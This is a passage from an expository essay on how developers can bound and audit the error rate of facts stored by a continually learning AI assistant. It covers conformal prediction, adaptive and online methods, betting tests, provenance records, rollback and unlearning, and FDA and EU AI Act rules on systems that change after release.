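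If a share *p* of the batch is false, a sample of 300 contains no false claims with probability (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This is 5 percent when *p* is 0.99 percent, so if more than 1 percent of the batch were false, fewer than one audit in twenty would find no errors. Finding one false claim raises the upper bound on *p*, at the same 95 percent confidence level, to 1.6 percent, and finding two raises it to 2.1 percent. An audit with two errors therefore can't confirm the developer's promise of at most 2 percent, but it doesn't show that the promise was broken either.

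Auditors also miss errors. If they miss one in five, they find errors at a rate of only 0.8*p*, and the bound rises to about 1.25 percent. If they miss four in five, it rises to 5 percent, which could easily happen if they check claims against the same directory the assistant used. A developer can estimate the share of errors that auditors miss by mixing known falsehoods into the sample, as long as these are as hard to spot as the real errors.

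The bound requires no assumption about the web because the developer drew the sample at random, giving every claim in the batch the same chance of selection, whoever wrote it. It doesn't cover next week's claims, which weren't in the batch. If a spammer targets the assistant on Monday, or a new law changes every shop's hours, the error rate can jump and the finished audit won't reflect it. Even the audited claims can become false by then. The bound also applies only to the batch as a whole, so it doesn't identify which unaudited claims are false.

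### From checked cases to the next one

Conformal prediction is a method for extending a guarantee from checked cases to a new one, and it does need an assumption. Suppose the assistant estimates when shops close, and somebody has checked its estimates for 99 shops. The method works as follows:

1. Record how many minutes each of the 99 estimates was wrong by. This is the shop's score.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest, say 30 minutes.
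3. For the next shop, give a range of 30 minutes either side of the estimate.

The range has a 90 percent chance of containing the right time. If the new shop is like the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking of all 100 errors, so the chance that it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the old ones is 90 in 100. In general, with *n* checked cases and a target error rate *a*, the method uses the score in place (*n* + 1)(1 − *a*), rounded up. This guarantee holds however bad the estimates are, but bad estimates make the range wider.

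The assumption is exchangeability, which means that the cases were equally likely to arrive in any order. Shops drawn at random from a fixed list satisfy it, but shops visited before and after a change in the law do not, because the largest errors will tend to come after the change.

The 90 percent is also an average over all shops. If four in five shops are in cities, the ranges could be right for 96 percent of city shops and only 66 percent of village shops. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes 2024 work by Cherian and colleagues that extended the method to language models' answers, with guarantees for different groups of questions.

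### Deleting doubtful claims from an answer

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, were the first to use conformal prediction to remove claims from a model's free-form answers. Their program splits an answer into claims, gives each a confidence score and deletes those below a threshold. To set the threshold, people label each claim in *n* sample answers as correct or incorrect. For each sample answer, the program finds the lowest threshold that leaves only correct claims. It then sorts these thresholds and picks one by the same rule as for the shops. If new questions are exchangeable with the samples, the claims left in a new answer are all correct with probability at least 1 − *a*.

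This guarantee holds even when the confidence scores are poor, but the program then has to delete more claims. The most successful score came from sampling five more answers from GPT-4 and counting how many repeated the claim. A falsehood that the model repeats consistently gets a high score, so the threshold has to rise above that score, which also removes many true claims.

Mohri and Hashimoto labelled GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three collections. About a quarter of its short biographies were entirely correct. Filtering raised this to about 80 percent but deleted around half of the claims. On questions people had typed into Google, filtering raised the share of entirely correct answers by about 15 percentage points and deleted a quarter of the claims. The gain was about the same on mathematics problems, where filtering deleted a tenth of the claims. When they repeatedly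 split the questions at random into halves for setting and testing the threshold, the result varied with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, so a developer who sets the threshold once from so few examples could get a lower share of correct answers than expected.

The method still has this drawback with newer models. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) tested it on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Each model could search Wikipedia up to three times before answering. The confidence score, based on a 2025 proposal by Feng and colleagues, measured how closely a claim matched the passages the model found. The table shows the results for 60 questions from each of three collections, with a target error rate of 5 percent.

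| Model and questions | Answers fully supported before filtering | Questions that still get an answer | Claims kept | Remaining answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, HotpotQA | 81% | 36% | 24% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Natural Questions | 65% | 17% | 11% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Luna, TriviaQA | 85% | 51% | 43% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 71% | 39% | 27% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 65% | 21% | 12% | 91% |
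| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 67% | 60% | 39% | 95% |

Several figures in the last column are below 95 percent even though the method met its target, because the guarantee counts an empty answer as fully supported. On Natural Questions, GPT-6 Luna returned nothing for 83 percent of the questions, and counting these as successes brings its success rate to about 98 percent. But 11 percent of the answers it did return contained something unsupported.

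The small samples explain some of the deletion. With only 30 labelled answers, a 5 percent target puts the threshold at the highest score that any unsupported claim received, so a single high-scoring mistake can remove every claim from most other answers. With a 10 percent target, GPT-6 Luna still answered 51 to 80 percent of the questions. With a 1 percent target, the method would delete everything unless it had at least 99 labelled answers.

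A more serious problem with the labels is that Rehman and Yeh had each model family judge whether the claims in its own answers were supported, so a mistake that the writer and the judge share doesn't appear in the table. The labels also record only whether the passages found support a claim, which doesn't establish that the claim is true.

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when exchangeability fails. They set thresholds for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using 50 labelled examples that GPT-4 had written. The share of fully correct answers could then fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics problems and at strict targets. The share also dropped sharply when they replaced 10, 25 or 50 percent of the true claims in the test answers with plausible falsehoods. Adding enough falsehoods to the labelled examples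 as well restored the guarantee, but many more answers came out empty. Developers who underestimated how many falsehoods the test answers would contain still missed the target. A small model trained to judge whether a text supports a claim scored claims about as well as large language models did, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

Other successors change what the method guarantees or how it removes claims. *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters descriptions of images, bounds the expected share of unsupported claims among those kept. This is closer to the assistant's 2 percent promise, because one mistake in a long answer no longer makes the whole answer count as a failure. But the bound applies to the average share per answer, and every answer counts equally, whatever its length. If nine answers contain one true claim each and a tenth contains eleven false ones, the average share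 is 10 percent, while 55 percent of all the claims are false.

Deletion can also leave an argument with a missing step. A filtered solution might keep "so *x* is 3" but lose the equation it came from. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes an earlier remedy that keeps a step only if it also keeps the steps it depends on, but this requires knowing the dependencies. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) instead samples whole answers whose claims all have high scores, and reports that these are more useful than answers with claims cut out, especially when the claims depend on one another.

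### A level that corrects itself

An assistant that reads the web can't count on exchangeable cases. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) points out that without exchangeability, no method can guarantee anything useful about the next case. Whatever range the assistant gives for a shop's hours, the shop might change them. A method can still guarantee something about the average over many cases. Gibbs and Candès obtain such a guarantee in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) by adjusting the method after every case.

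The program keeps a level *a*(*t*), which starts near the target error rate *a*. For each new shop, it gives a range wide enough to have contained the right time in a share 1 − *a*(*t*) of past cases. A lower level therefore means a wider range. When somebody has checked the shop, err(*t*) is 1 if the range missed the right time and 0 if it didn't, and the level moves by

*a*(*t* + 1) = *a*(*t*) + *g*(*a* − err(*t*)),

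where *g* is a step size. With *a* = 0.1 and *g* = 0.01, the level falls by 0.009 after a miss and rises by 0.001 after a hit, so one miss balances nine hits.

The level can't run away. Below 0, the range covers the whole day and can't miss, so the level rises again. Above 1, the range is empty and always misses, so the level falls. It therefore stays between −*g* and 1 + *g*. Adding up all the moves over *T* cases gives

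*a*(*T* + 1) − *a*(1) = *gT*(*a* − average error),

and since the left side is limited, the average error must be close to *a*:

|average error − *a*| ≤ (max{*a*(1), 1 − *a*(1)} + *g*)/(*gT*).

If the level also starts at 0.1, the right side is 0.91/(0.01*T*), or 91/*T*. The average error is within 9.1 percentage points of the target after 1,000 cases and within 0.91 points after 10,000. The bound requires a correct label after each case, but no other assumption about the shops, the web or anyone's honesty.

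The 9.1-point bound is looser than it needs to be for errors above the target, which matter most. The level starts at 0.1 and can fall only to −0.01, so misses can exceed the target number by at most 0.11/0.01 = 11. After 1,000 cases, the average error is therefore at most 11.1 percent. It can be as much as 9.1 points below the target, which would mean the method has been too cautious.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily swings in share prices, with a target error rate of 10 percent. Ranges with a fixed level often failed to contain the swings in the share price of Fannie Mae, an American mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive level, the error rate over windows of 500 trading days varied about as much as it would by chance alone.

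A method can meet the bound without any skill at prediction. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) describes a "Trivial Predictor" that repeatedly gives an unlimited range nine times and then an empty one. It misses exactly one case in ten without looking at any data. Its number of misses is always less than one away from the target, so it satisfies the bound by a much wider margin than the real method does. An assistant that judges claims could do the equivalent by leaving nine claims undecided and getting the tenth wrong.

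A developer must therefore measure the average error and also how wide the ranges are, or what share of claims the assistant decides. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) adds that a good average doesn't guarantee reliability at any particular time. A method could be right every day for nine months and then wrong every day of the tenth. So the developer should also measure the error on recent cases and on each subject separately.

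A very tight limit on long-run misses makes the chance of a miss vary from case to case, even when nothing in the world changes. An ideal method that misses with a chance of exactly 10 percent each time will typically end up about 30 misses above or below 1,000 after 10,000 cases. Adaptive conformal inference never allows more than 11 too many, so it has to widen its ranges after a run of bad luck, and its chance of missing the next case keeps changing. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) proved in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that when cases are independent and come from one fixed distribution, a limit that lets the surplus of misses grow in proportion to √*T*, where *T* is the number of cases, doesn't worsen the rate at which errors in the chance of a miss add up. Any limit that grows more slowly does. They achieve the best possible rate by using ordinary conformal prediction and overriding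 it only when the running total of misses is about to break the limit.

### Calibration and regret against an adversary

Calibration can also be guaranteed however the world changes. Suppose a forecaster states each day how likely a claim is to be true, and an adversary decides whether it is. If she follows a fixed rule, the adversary can make the claim false whenever the rule gives 50 percent or more and true whenever it gives less, so her forecasts will stay badly calibrated forever. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that she can avoid this by choosing her forecasts partly at random, if the adversary has to decide before seeing her choice. In the long run, her calibration error becomes as small as she likes, whatever the adversary does.

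Foster's simpler proof, published in 1999, shows how. Suppose the forecaster uses only round figures, and the claims she put at 60 percent have come true too often and those at 70 percent too rarely. Today she picks one of the two figures at random. If the claim turns out true, her record gets worse if she said 60 and better if she said 70. If it turns out false, the effects are reversed. With the right chances for each figure, the expected effects nearly cancel whichever way the adversary decides. Such a pair always exists unless some figure already has a perfect record, because claims put at 0 percent can't come true too rarely and those at 100 percent can't come true too often.

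The forecaster in this proof knows nothing about the claims, so a good calibration record is no evidence that a system knows its subject. If four in five claims are true, an assistant that gives every claim 80 percent is calibrated even though it can't tell true claims from false ones. Its Brier score would be 0.16, while a forecaster who recognised every falsehood would score 0. Developers should therefore report calibration together with a score like the Brier score.

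Regret is the number of errors a system makes beyond those of the best single option in hindsight. Suppose a developer has ten verifiers and doesn't know which to trust. A standard algorithm starts by giving them equal weights. For each claim, it follows one verifier, chosen at random with probability proportional to its weight. Once the claim is labelled, the algorithm cuts the weight of every verifier that was wrong by about 4 percent. Over *T* claims and *N* verifiers, the expected regret is at most √(*T* ln *N*/2), for any sequence of claims. With ten verifiers and 10,000 claims, the algorithm makes at most about 107 more mistakes on average than the best verifier, which adds about 1.1 percentage points to the error rate.

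This guarantee also concerns a long-run total, and it is only relative to the best single verifier. If all ten verifiers rely on the same directory and the best of them is wrong 30 percent of the time, the algorithm may be wrong 31 percent of the time and still meet the guarantee. In a changing world, the best single verifier over two years may also have been poor in each of them. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone point out in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) that low regret does not imply correct coverage either, although their *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (2025) achieves both.

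### Tests that allow repeated looks

A developer who audits every week will want to know when errors start to rise. If each audit uses an ordinary statistical test with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm over a year of 52 independent tests is 93 percent. Checking the accumulated data every day and stopping when they seem alarming raises the risk in a similar way. Anytime-valid tests avoid this problem, and they are easiest to understand as a bet.

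The developer starts with an imaginary dollar and bets against the claim that at most 2 percent of what the assistant stores is false. She audits stored claims at random. Each false claim multiplies her money by 0.05/0.02 = 2.5, and each true one multiplies it by 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97. If exactly 2 percent are false, the average factor is 0.02 × 2.5 + 0.98 × (0.95/0.98) = 1, so the bet is fair. If fewer are false, she loses on average. A theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 implies that, in a fair or losing game like this, a dollar has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. She can therefore check her total after every audit, for as long as she likes, and raise the alarm at 20 dollars with a total false-alarm risk of at most 5 percent.

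Suppose she checks 50 claims a week.

| Week | False claims among 50 | Money at the end of the week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $0.54 |
| 2 | 3 | $1.97 |
| 3 | 4 | $18.46 |
| 4 | 2 | $25.94 |

The alarm goes off in the fourth week, when she has found ten false claims among 200. With a true error rate of 5 percent, it would typically go off after around 180 audited claims.

If the store is sound for a long time before it gets worse, the bet loses nearly all its money. After 1,000 claims with 2 percent false, she would typically have a few millionths of a dollar left, and detecting a later rise to 5 percent would take more than 900 further claims. She can avoid this by dividing the dollar into twelve parts and starting a new bet with one part each month. A month's bet must then grow 240-fold on its own to raise the alarm, which takes about 340 claims at a 5 percent error rate, however long the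 good period lasted. The test applies to the claims as a group, and the lack of an alarm doesn't prove that the error rate is below 2 percent.

### Late, selective and borrowed labels

All these methods need ground-truth labels, but they differ in what happens when the labels are late or incomplete. None of them establishes that a particular claim is true.

| Guarantee | What it concerns | Late labels | Labels for only some cases |
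|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | One batch, as a group | The result comes late but still holds for that batch | Fails unless the developer chose the cases at random |
| Conformal prediction and filtering | The next case, averaged over similar cases | The examples may no longer resemble new cases | Holds only for cases like the labelled ones |
| Adaptive conformal inference | The long-run average | The bound gets looser | Holds only for the labelled cases |
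| Calibration | Groups with the same stated confidence, in the long run | Corrections come later | Holds only for the labelled claims |
| Regret | The long-run total, compared with the best option | The bound gets looser | Needs a different algorithm, with a weaker bound |
| Betting test | The stream of claims, as a group | The alarm comes late | Fails unless the developer chose the claims at random |

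*Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) shows that, in the adaptive method, the level can overshoot by an amount that grows in proportion to the longest delay, because misses reported after the level has passed 0 can still push it further down. If labels arrive up to 100 cases late, the surplus of misses in the earlier example can reach 100 instead of 11, and the average error after 1,000 cases could be 20 percent. How much a delay matters in practice depends on how quickly conditions change, and *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) recommends comparing the delay with the time over which past errors still help to predict new ones.

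Selective labels are harder to notice. Users may correct the assistant about restaurants but never about medieval history. Suppose 30 percent of its answers get labels and the adaptive method keeps the error rate on those answers at the 10 percent target, while 30 percent of the unlabeled answers are wrong. The overall error rate is 24 percent, but the developer sees only the 10 percent rate on labeled answers.

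Labelling randomly chosen cases removes this bias but makes the guarantee much weaker. For randomly revealed labels, *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) proves a bound on the shortfall in coverage that shrinks as the cube root of the number of cases grows. With 100 candidate thresholds, the shortfall could be as large as 53 percentage points after 1,000 cases, which makes the guarantee almost useless, and 5.3 points after a million. This is a worst-case bound, so the method may well do better in practice.

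The guarantees fail if the labels are wrong. The adaptive method brings the reported error rate to its target, regardless of the real rate. If the labels record half of all misses as hits, a reported error rate of 10 percent means a real rate of 20 percent. An audit, a calibration record or a bet is circular if its labels come from the same directory that the assistant learned from.

Random mistakes in the labels have a different effect, which Wang and colleagues studied on an image-recognition task. If each label has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, most wrong labels turn hits into apparent misses, because there are many more hits. The method then widens its ranges until the real error rate is about 5.6 percent, which is more cautious than the 10 percent target requires. If 15 percent of labels are wrong, apparent misses will exceed 10 percent even when the ranges include everything, and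 the level will keep falling without end. Wang and colleagues partly repair this by ignoring any reported miss when the range includes every possible answer, since a real miss is then impossible. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents a method that can remove the effect of wrong labels entirely, but only if the mistakes are spread evenly over the possible answers and their rate is known. Mistakes copied from a common source usually meet neither condition.

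### A proposal for worst-case guarantees

These methods guarantee properties of a system's answers without controlling how it learns. *A Research Programme for Continual and Neurosymbolic Learning in Epistemic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a position paper that has not been peer reviewed, calls for a form of continual learning with worst-case guarantees on a model's predictions throughout learning. To achieve this, it proposes representing epistemic uncertainty, which comes from knowing only part of the world, and reducing it both with new data and with explicit rules (the "neurosymbolic" part of the title).

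One tool from this field is a credal set, a collection of probability distributions that are all still plausible. Instead of putting the chance of Sunday opening at 80 percent, an assistant might put it between 60 and 90 percent and store a claim only if the lower figure was high enough. This is a sensible way to avoid false precision when a website is too new to have a known record.

These guarantees are still a goal. An earlier position paper in the same field, *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (2025), acknowledged that most of its methods gave no statistical guarantee of coverage unless combined with conformal prediction. It also described a common framework for uncertainty and continual learning as an entirely open problem. Many existing proofs about continual learning concern how much a model retains rather than whether what it learns is true.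 For example, *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (2026) bounds how much a model forgets under three schedules for the size of its training steps.

A worst-case guarantee would also depend on which possibilities the system considers. If the credal set leaves out what is happening, such as a directory that has started to sell false listings, the guarantee doesn't apply. If it includes every possibility, the lowest probability of almost any claim is close to zero, so the assistant stores nothing. Between these extremes, the evidence still limits the guarantee. For example, representing uncertainty better wouldn't help the generator that faced six groups of claims and couldn't tell which one was false.

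## What can a developer promise, and how would a breach show?

A developer who can't promise that every stored claim is true can still promise how the assistant will use those claims. The developer controls that use, and outsiders can test it. Railway and aircraft engineers treat unreliable parts in a similar way, and *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) applies their methods to AI. The paper uses "error" for an incorrect value inside a system and "failure" for a departure from specified or expected behaviour. A false memory of the pharmacy's Sunday hours is an error, and it becomes a failure when the assistant tells a user not to go there on Sunday.

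Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody understands AI components well enough to keep errors out of them, and they consider proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative. They recommend catching errors before they cause failures and limiting the harm from the remaining failures, as when a faulty train stops. For the assistant, this could mean recording where each claim came from, keeping unsupported claims separate from supported ones, being able to undo updates, and withdrawing a claim when its source withdraws it.

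### Recording where a claim came from

Provenance is the record of where a claim came from and what happened to it on the way. When the assistant stores the pharmacy's hours, it also stores the page's address, the date, the exact passage and the versions of the programs that read and reworded it. To expose later tampering, a program computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the record changes. Each fingerprint also covers the one before it:

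*h*(*t*) = *H*(*h*(*t* − 1), record *t*).

If somebody edits a record from March, its fingerprint and all the later ones stop matching. The developer could hide an edit by recomputing the chain, so an outsider should receive the latest fingerprint every week. A source can also sign its page digitally, which lets anyone check that the holder of a secret key approved exactly that text.

An auditor can test this promise by drawing stored claims at random, looking up the passage recorded for each one and checking that the claim matches it. She can also alter a copy of an old record to see whether the software detects the change.

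But signatures and fingerprints only show who said something and that the record hasn't changed. If the directory signs a page that wrongly lists the pharmacy as closed on Sundays, the signature is still valid. A provenance record can also be complete without showing that anything supports the conclusion. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), separates evidence that supports a conclusion from events that merely influenced it, and notes that a false memory can cause an action without supporting any conclusion. Few of the 71 works it covers report tamper-resistant records, and it found no benchmark that tests the whole chain from source to answer.

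### Keeping unsupported claims apart

Wang and Wu (2026), in *PAGR*, propose strictly separating claims into three kinds. A base claim comes directly from a source that the developer has admitted as evidence. A derived claim follows from base claims by declared rules and carries a proof that a program can check. Everything else is a hypothesis, including anything a language model only rates as likely. A model may suggest where to look, but no score or model output can turn a hypothesis into a certified claim.

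The program starts with the base claims and repeatedly adds whatever the rules allow until nothing new appears. If every base claim is true and every rule is valid, each added claim is true, so everything certified is true. Wang and Wu stress that claims are certified only relative to the declared evidence and rules, and that taking in a source does not show it is correct. If the developer accepts the directory as a source, the assistant certifies the false Sunday hours and everything that follows from them.

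An auditor can easily test the separation by replacing the language model with a different one and recomputing the certified claims from the same base claims and rules. The result should be identical, although the assistant may find different claims when it searches. In a real assistant, however, a model usually also reads the page and extracts the base claim. A replacement could misread "closed Mondays" as "closed Sundays", so extraction needs its own test.

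*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) describes an even stricter rule, under which a guard accepts a claim only if it holds in every possible world that fits the observations. A directory listing fits both a world where the pharmacy is open on Sundays and one where it is closed, so the guard would wait for a better observation, such as a visit. This rule would leave most claims from the web undecided. It also depends on the list of possible worlds and the background knowledge, which the developer supplies and the guard can't verify.

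Recording who made each claim is a less demanding design that already seems to help. In *Ground Truth First*, Spencer (2026) generated facts about fictional people, had a model turn them into chats and emails, and planted misleading messages among them. A memory system that stored other people's statements as claims attributed to them by name made no unsupported assertions in 42 trials, and neither did a system that kept the raw transcript. Some systems that stored such messages as plain facts did make unsupported assertions.

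The 42 trials used only 14 different questions. Even if these were a random sample, 14 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 19 percent at 95 percent confidence. Spencer also fixed the attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker could adapt them. An attacker might get the assistant to summarise a planted claim, so that the summary looks like the assistant's own knowledge. In Spencer's wider tests, one planted message got back in through a record of past episodes.

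### Undoing an update

When a claim changes, a versioned memory adds a new version and never overwrites the old one. For each version, it records the period in which the claim was true and the period in which the assistant held it. The developer can then see which claims the assistant held on a given date and restore the memory to that date.

The stored result of a check should also name the version it tested, and expire when that version is replaced. In Alglave and Cousot's main example, an assistant helps a woman called Oma renew her passport. It checks her draft and records that the form is ready. Oma then edits a required field, but the successful check stays in the assistant's context. The result still holds for the old draft, but it gives no reason to submit the new one.

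To test the promise, an auditor takes a fingerprint of the assistant's memory, lets the assistant learn for a week, asks for a rollback, and checks that a new fingerprint matches the first. She should also ask the assistant the same questions before the week and after the rollback and compare the answers, because a program may have kept a copy of the newer claims outside the memory.

Rollback can't remove a falsehood that was already there on the chosen date, and it also removes true claims. At the error rates measured for GPT-5.4, undoing one week would delete 642 true claims along with 12 false ones. Rollback also can't recall an email the assistant has already sent. The developer has to know something is wrong before rolling back, and regression tests seldom detect a lie about a single fact.

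Keeping old versions can cause errors if the assistant sees them when it answers. Spencer compared two ways of presenting facts that had changed. A model answered 79 of 81 questions correctly when the history was in ordinary prose, but only 72 when it saw explicit old and new versions, because it sometimes gave the outdated one. A developer could avoid this by showing old versions only when a question is about the past.

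### Withdrawing a claim and what depends on it

If the directory corrects its listing, the assistant should drop the old hours and whatever it inferred from them. Database researchers have an algebra for this, which Wang and Wu also use. Let *d* stand for the directory's listing, *n* for a listing in the local newspaper, and *o* for a record that the village has only one pharmacy. A plus sign means that either item is enough, and multiplication means that both are necessary:

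- "The pharmacy is closed on Sundays" has the provenance *d* + *n*.
- "No pharmacy in the village is open on Sundays" has the provenance (*d* + *n*)*o*.

When a source withdraws its statement, the program sets that source's letter to 0 and leaves the others at 1. A claim whose expression becomes 0 has lost its support. If the directory withdraws its listing, both expressions are still 1, so both claims stay. That is right if the newspaper phoned the pharmacy. If it copied the directory instead, its listing should have the provenance *dn*, and the first expression should be *d* + *dn*. Setting *d* to 0 would then remove both claims. An unrecorded copy can therefore make the program keep a false claim after the original source has corrected it.

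The promise also needs a time limit. Most web pages don't announce corrections, so the assistant has to revisit them. If it checks every source once a day and takes up to two hours to repair its memory, it stops using a withdrawn claim within 26 hours. But the limit applies only after the source withdraws the claim, and the directory might list the wrong hours for years before that. Sources also withdraw true claims, for example after a legal threat, so the assistant should stop using a withdrawn claim but keep it on record, marked as withdrawn.

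An auditor can test the limit by publishing a harmless, recognisable claim on her own web page. Once the assistant has stored the claim and drawn conclusions from it, she withdraws it and measures how long the assistant keeps using it. She should look for the claim in search indexes, summaries and backups as well as in the main memory. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes memory software that confirms erasure in three registered stores, but a copy that another program made outside those stores would survive.

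### Safeguards that run without doing anything

Bhardwaj and colleagues make this software, and the most useful part of their paper is a list of the software's faults. They found ten mechanisms that they had built correctly and connected to the running system but that had no effect, or none that anyone could observe. One was meant to forget less trusted facts sooner. The program called it for every fact, but it looked for the trust scores in the wrong table, so it did nothing and produced no error message. Another, which also produced no error message, was meant to learn which search methods work best. After 5,657 recorded uses, it had credited each of its 459 options with exactly as much success as failure, so it had learned nothing.

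Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that a signal produced by a mechanism can't reveal that mechanism's failure. They now test for effects instead, for example by checking that an estimate has moved after a given number of observations. Other developers could do the same. To test a withdrawal program, they could plant a claim, run the program and check that the claim has disappeared, since a count of how often the program ran is poor evidence that it withdrew anything. Bhardwaj and colleagues retracted two of their earlier claims about the product, which makes their account of its faults fairly credible, but they have not yet tested the system end to end.

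### Why weights are harder

These promises are much harder to keep if the assistant learns by changing its weights. A note in a stored memory is a separate item with its own record, but a training step adjusts many weights to fit many examples, so no single weight stores the pharmacy's hours and no list shows what else the model inferred from them. A training log shows which text the model was trained on, but not which passage led to a given answer. Influence functions estimate how an answer would have changed if training had left out one example, but checking the estimate exactly requires retraining the model.

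A developer can easily roll back a model by keeping a copy of its earlier weights. Removing a single claim is harder. The sure way is to return to a copy from before the model learned the claim and repeat all later training without it. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes a way to reduce this work by splitting the training data among several models that answer jointly, so that removing an example means retraining only one of them. With 20 equal parts, this takes about a twentieth of the work, but each model learns from less data.

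Cheaper methods train the model to stop giving the false answer. O'Neill and colleagues found that a model can retain a fact it no longer states, so an auditor can't verify that these methods worked just by asking the model questions. A developer who wants to promise prompt correction should therefore use training mainly for skills and keep changeable facts in a stored memory.

### What regulators ask of products that keep changing

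The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a way to authorise medical devices that will change later. The manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the planned changes and the methods for developing and testing them, and assess their effects. Once FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. For example, the plan for a program that looks for fractures in X-rays might allow retraining on images from new hospitals, but require the manufacturer to discard any version that finds fewer than 92 percent of the fractures in a fixed test set.

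*Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) notes that the FDA recommends that the plan cover a limited number of specific modifications, and Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that a change outside the plan needs a new submission. Knobbe Martens points out that the guidance is not binding. The FDA's approach suits promises about conduct, because a manufacturer can name a procedure and a test in advance, but it does not suit a list of facts that nobody has read yet. The FDA's standard is safety and effectiveness, so whether what a device learns is true matters only if it affects the test results. If the radiologists who labelled the test images all missed the same kind of fracture, a retrained program could miss it too and still pass.

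The European Union AI Act's two provisions on systems that keep learning apply only to high-risk systems. These include tools that rank job applicants, but not normally assistants that remember restaurants. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that a system can become high-risk when someone uses it for a new purpose, and that this is harder to judge for general-purpose systems.

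The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider must also remove or minimize the risk of feedback loops, in which the system's own biased outputs shape what it later takes in. Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the EU AI Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial.

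The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act to postpone the accuracy rules until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and until 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because they belong to regulated products. Article 43(4) keeps the Act's general date of 2 August 2026, but it has little to apply to until the rules that define high-risk systems take effect. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

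Neither article requires a system to learn only what is true. Article 15 sets no numerical threshold for accuracy and doesn't require labels that are independent of the system's sources, so a provider could measure accuracy against the directory the system learned from. Its rule on feedback loops mentions biased outputs, but ordinary mistakes can feed back too, as NELL's beliefs about cookies show. Its rules on data poisoning concern deliberate attacks, so they would not cover a website that lists the wrong hours by mistake.

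The Act is also unclear about how exactly a provider must determine changes in advance. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes learning as automatically adapting how a system carries out its functions, and this may or may not include adding a note to stored memory. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a group of companies that adopted the rules early complains that the Act's description of "substantial modification" is vague.

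### A duty to avoid negligent falsehoods

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans and colleagues proposed that AI systems should avoid negligent falsehoods, statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when it should have been feasible for the system to recognise this. They chose this standard over a ban on lying because a lie depends on what the speaker believes and intends, which is hard to establish for an AI system. They also proposed institutions to evaluate systems before and after release.

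The negligence standard allows honest mistakes. If the assistant phones the pharmacy and hears an out-of-date recording, its false statement about Sunday hours may not be negligent. If it repeats a directory despite having a record that the directory was wrong about half the shops in the village, the statement is probably negligent. Provenance makes this judgement possible by showing what information the assistant had at the time. But somebody still has to decide what probability of falsehood is acceptable and how much checking is feasible. A developer who promised only to avoid negligence could also keep that promise while the assistant's memory filled with falsehoods that no reasonable check would have caught.

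Whoever judges negligence must first judge what is false, which gives them power over what millions of people read. Evans and colleagues worried that political interests could capture the evaluators and use truthfulness standards for censorship and propaganda. For example, a government might declare its own unemployment figures true and any system that questions them negligent.

One way to limit this power is to judge only claims that people can check independently, such as opening hours, and to leave contested history and politics alone. This is sensible, but it excludes many of the most damaging falsehoods. Several competing evaluators would be harder to capture than one, though they could still share errors if they consulted the same sources. Publishing the evidence for each verdict would let others find such errors. The standard could also exempt attributed statements, so that an assistant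 may say "the ministry reports that unemployment fell". That protects disagreement, but it would also let a careless system attach "some websites say" to anything. Evaluators could instead judge honesty, meaning whether a system says what it believes. This would require no official view of the facts, but an honest system can still be wrong, and the evaluator would have to find out what the system believes.

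For a single product, the developer can avoid much of this dispute by stating, before anyone knows the results, which claims the guarantee covers and how to check them.

### A guarantee for the assistant

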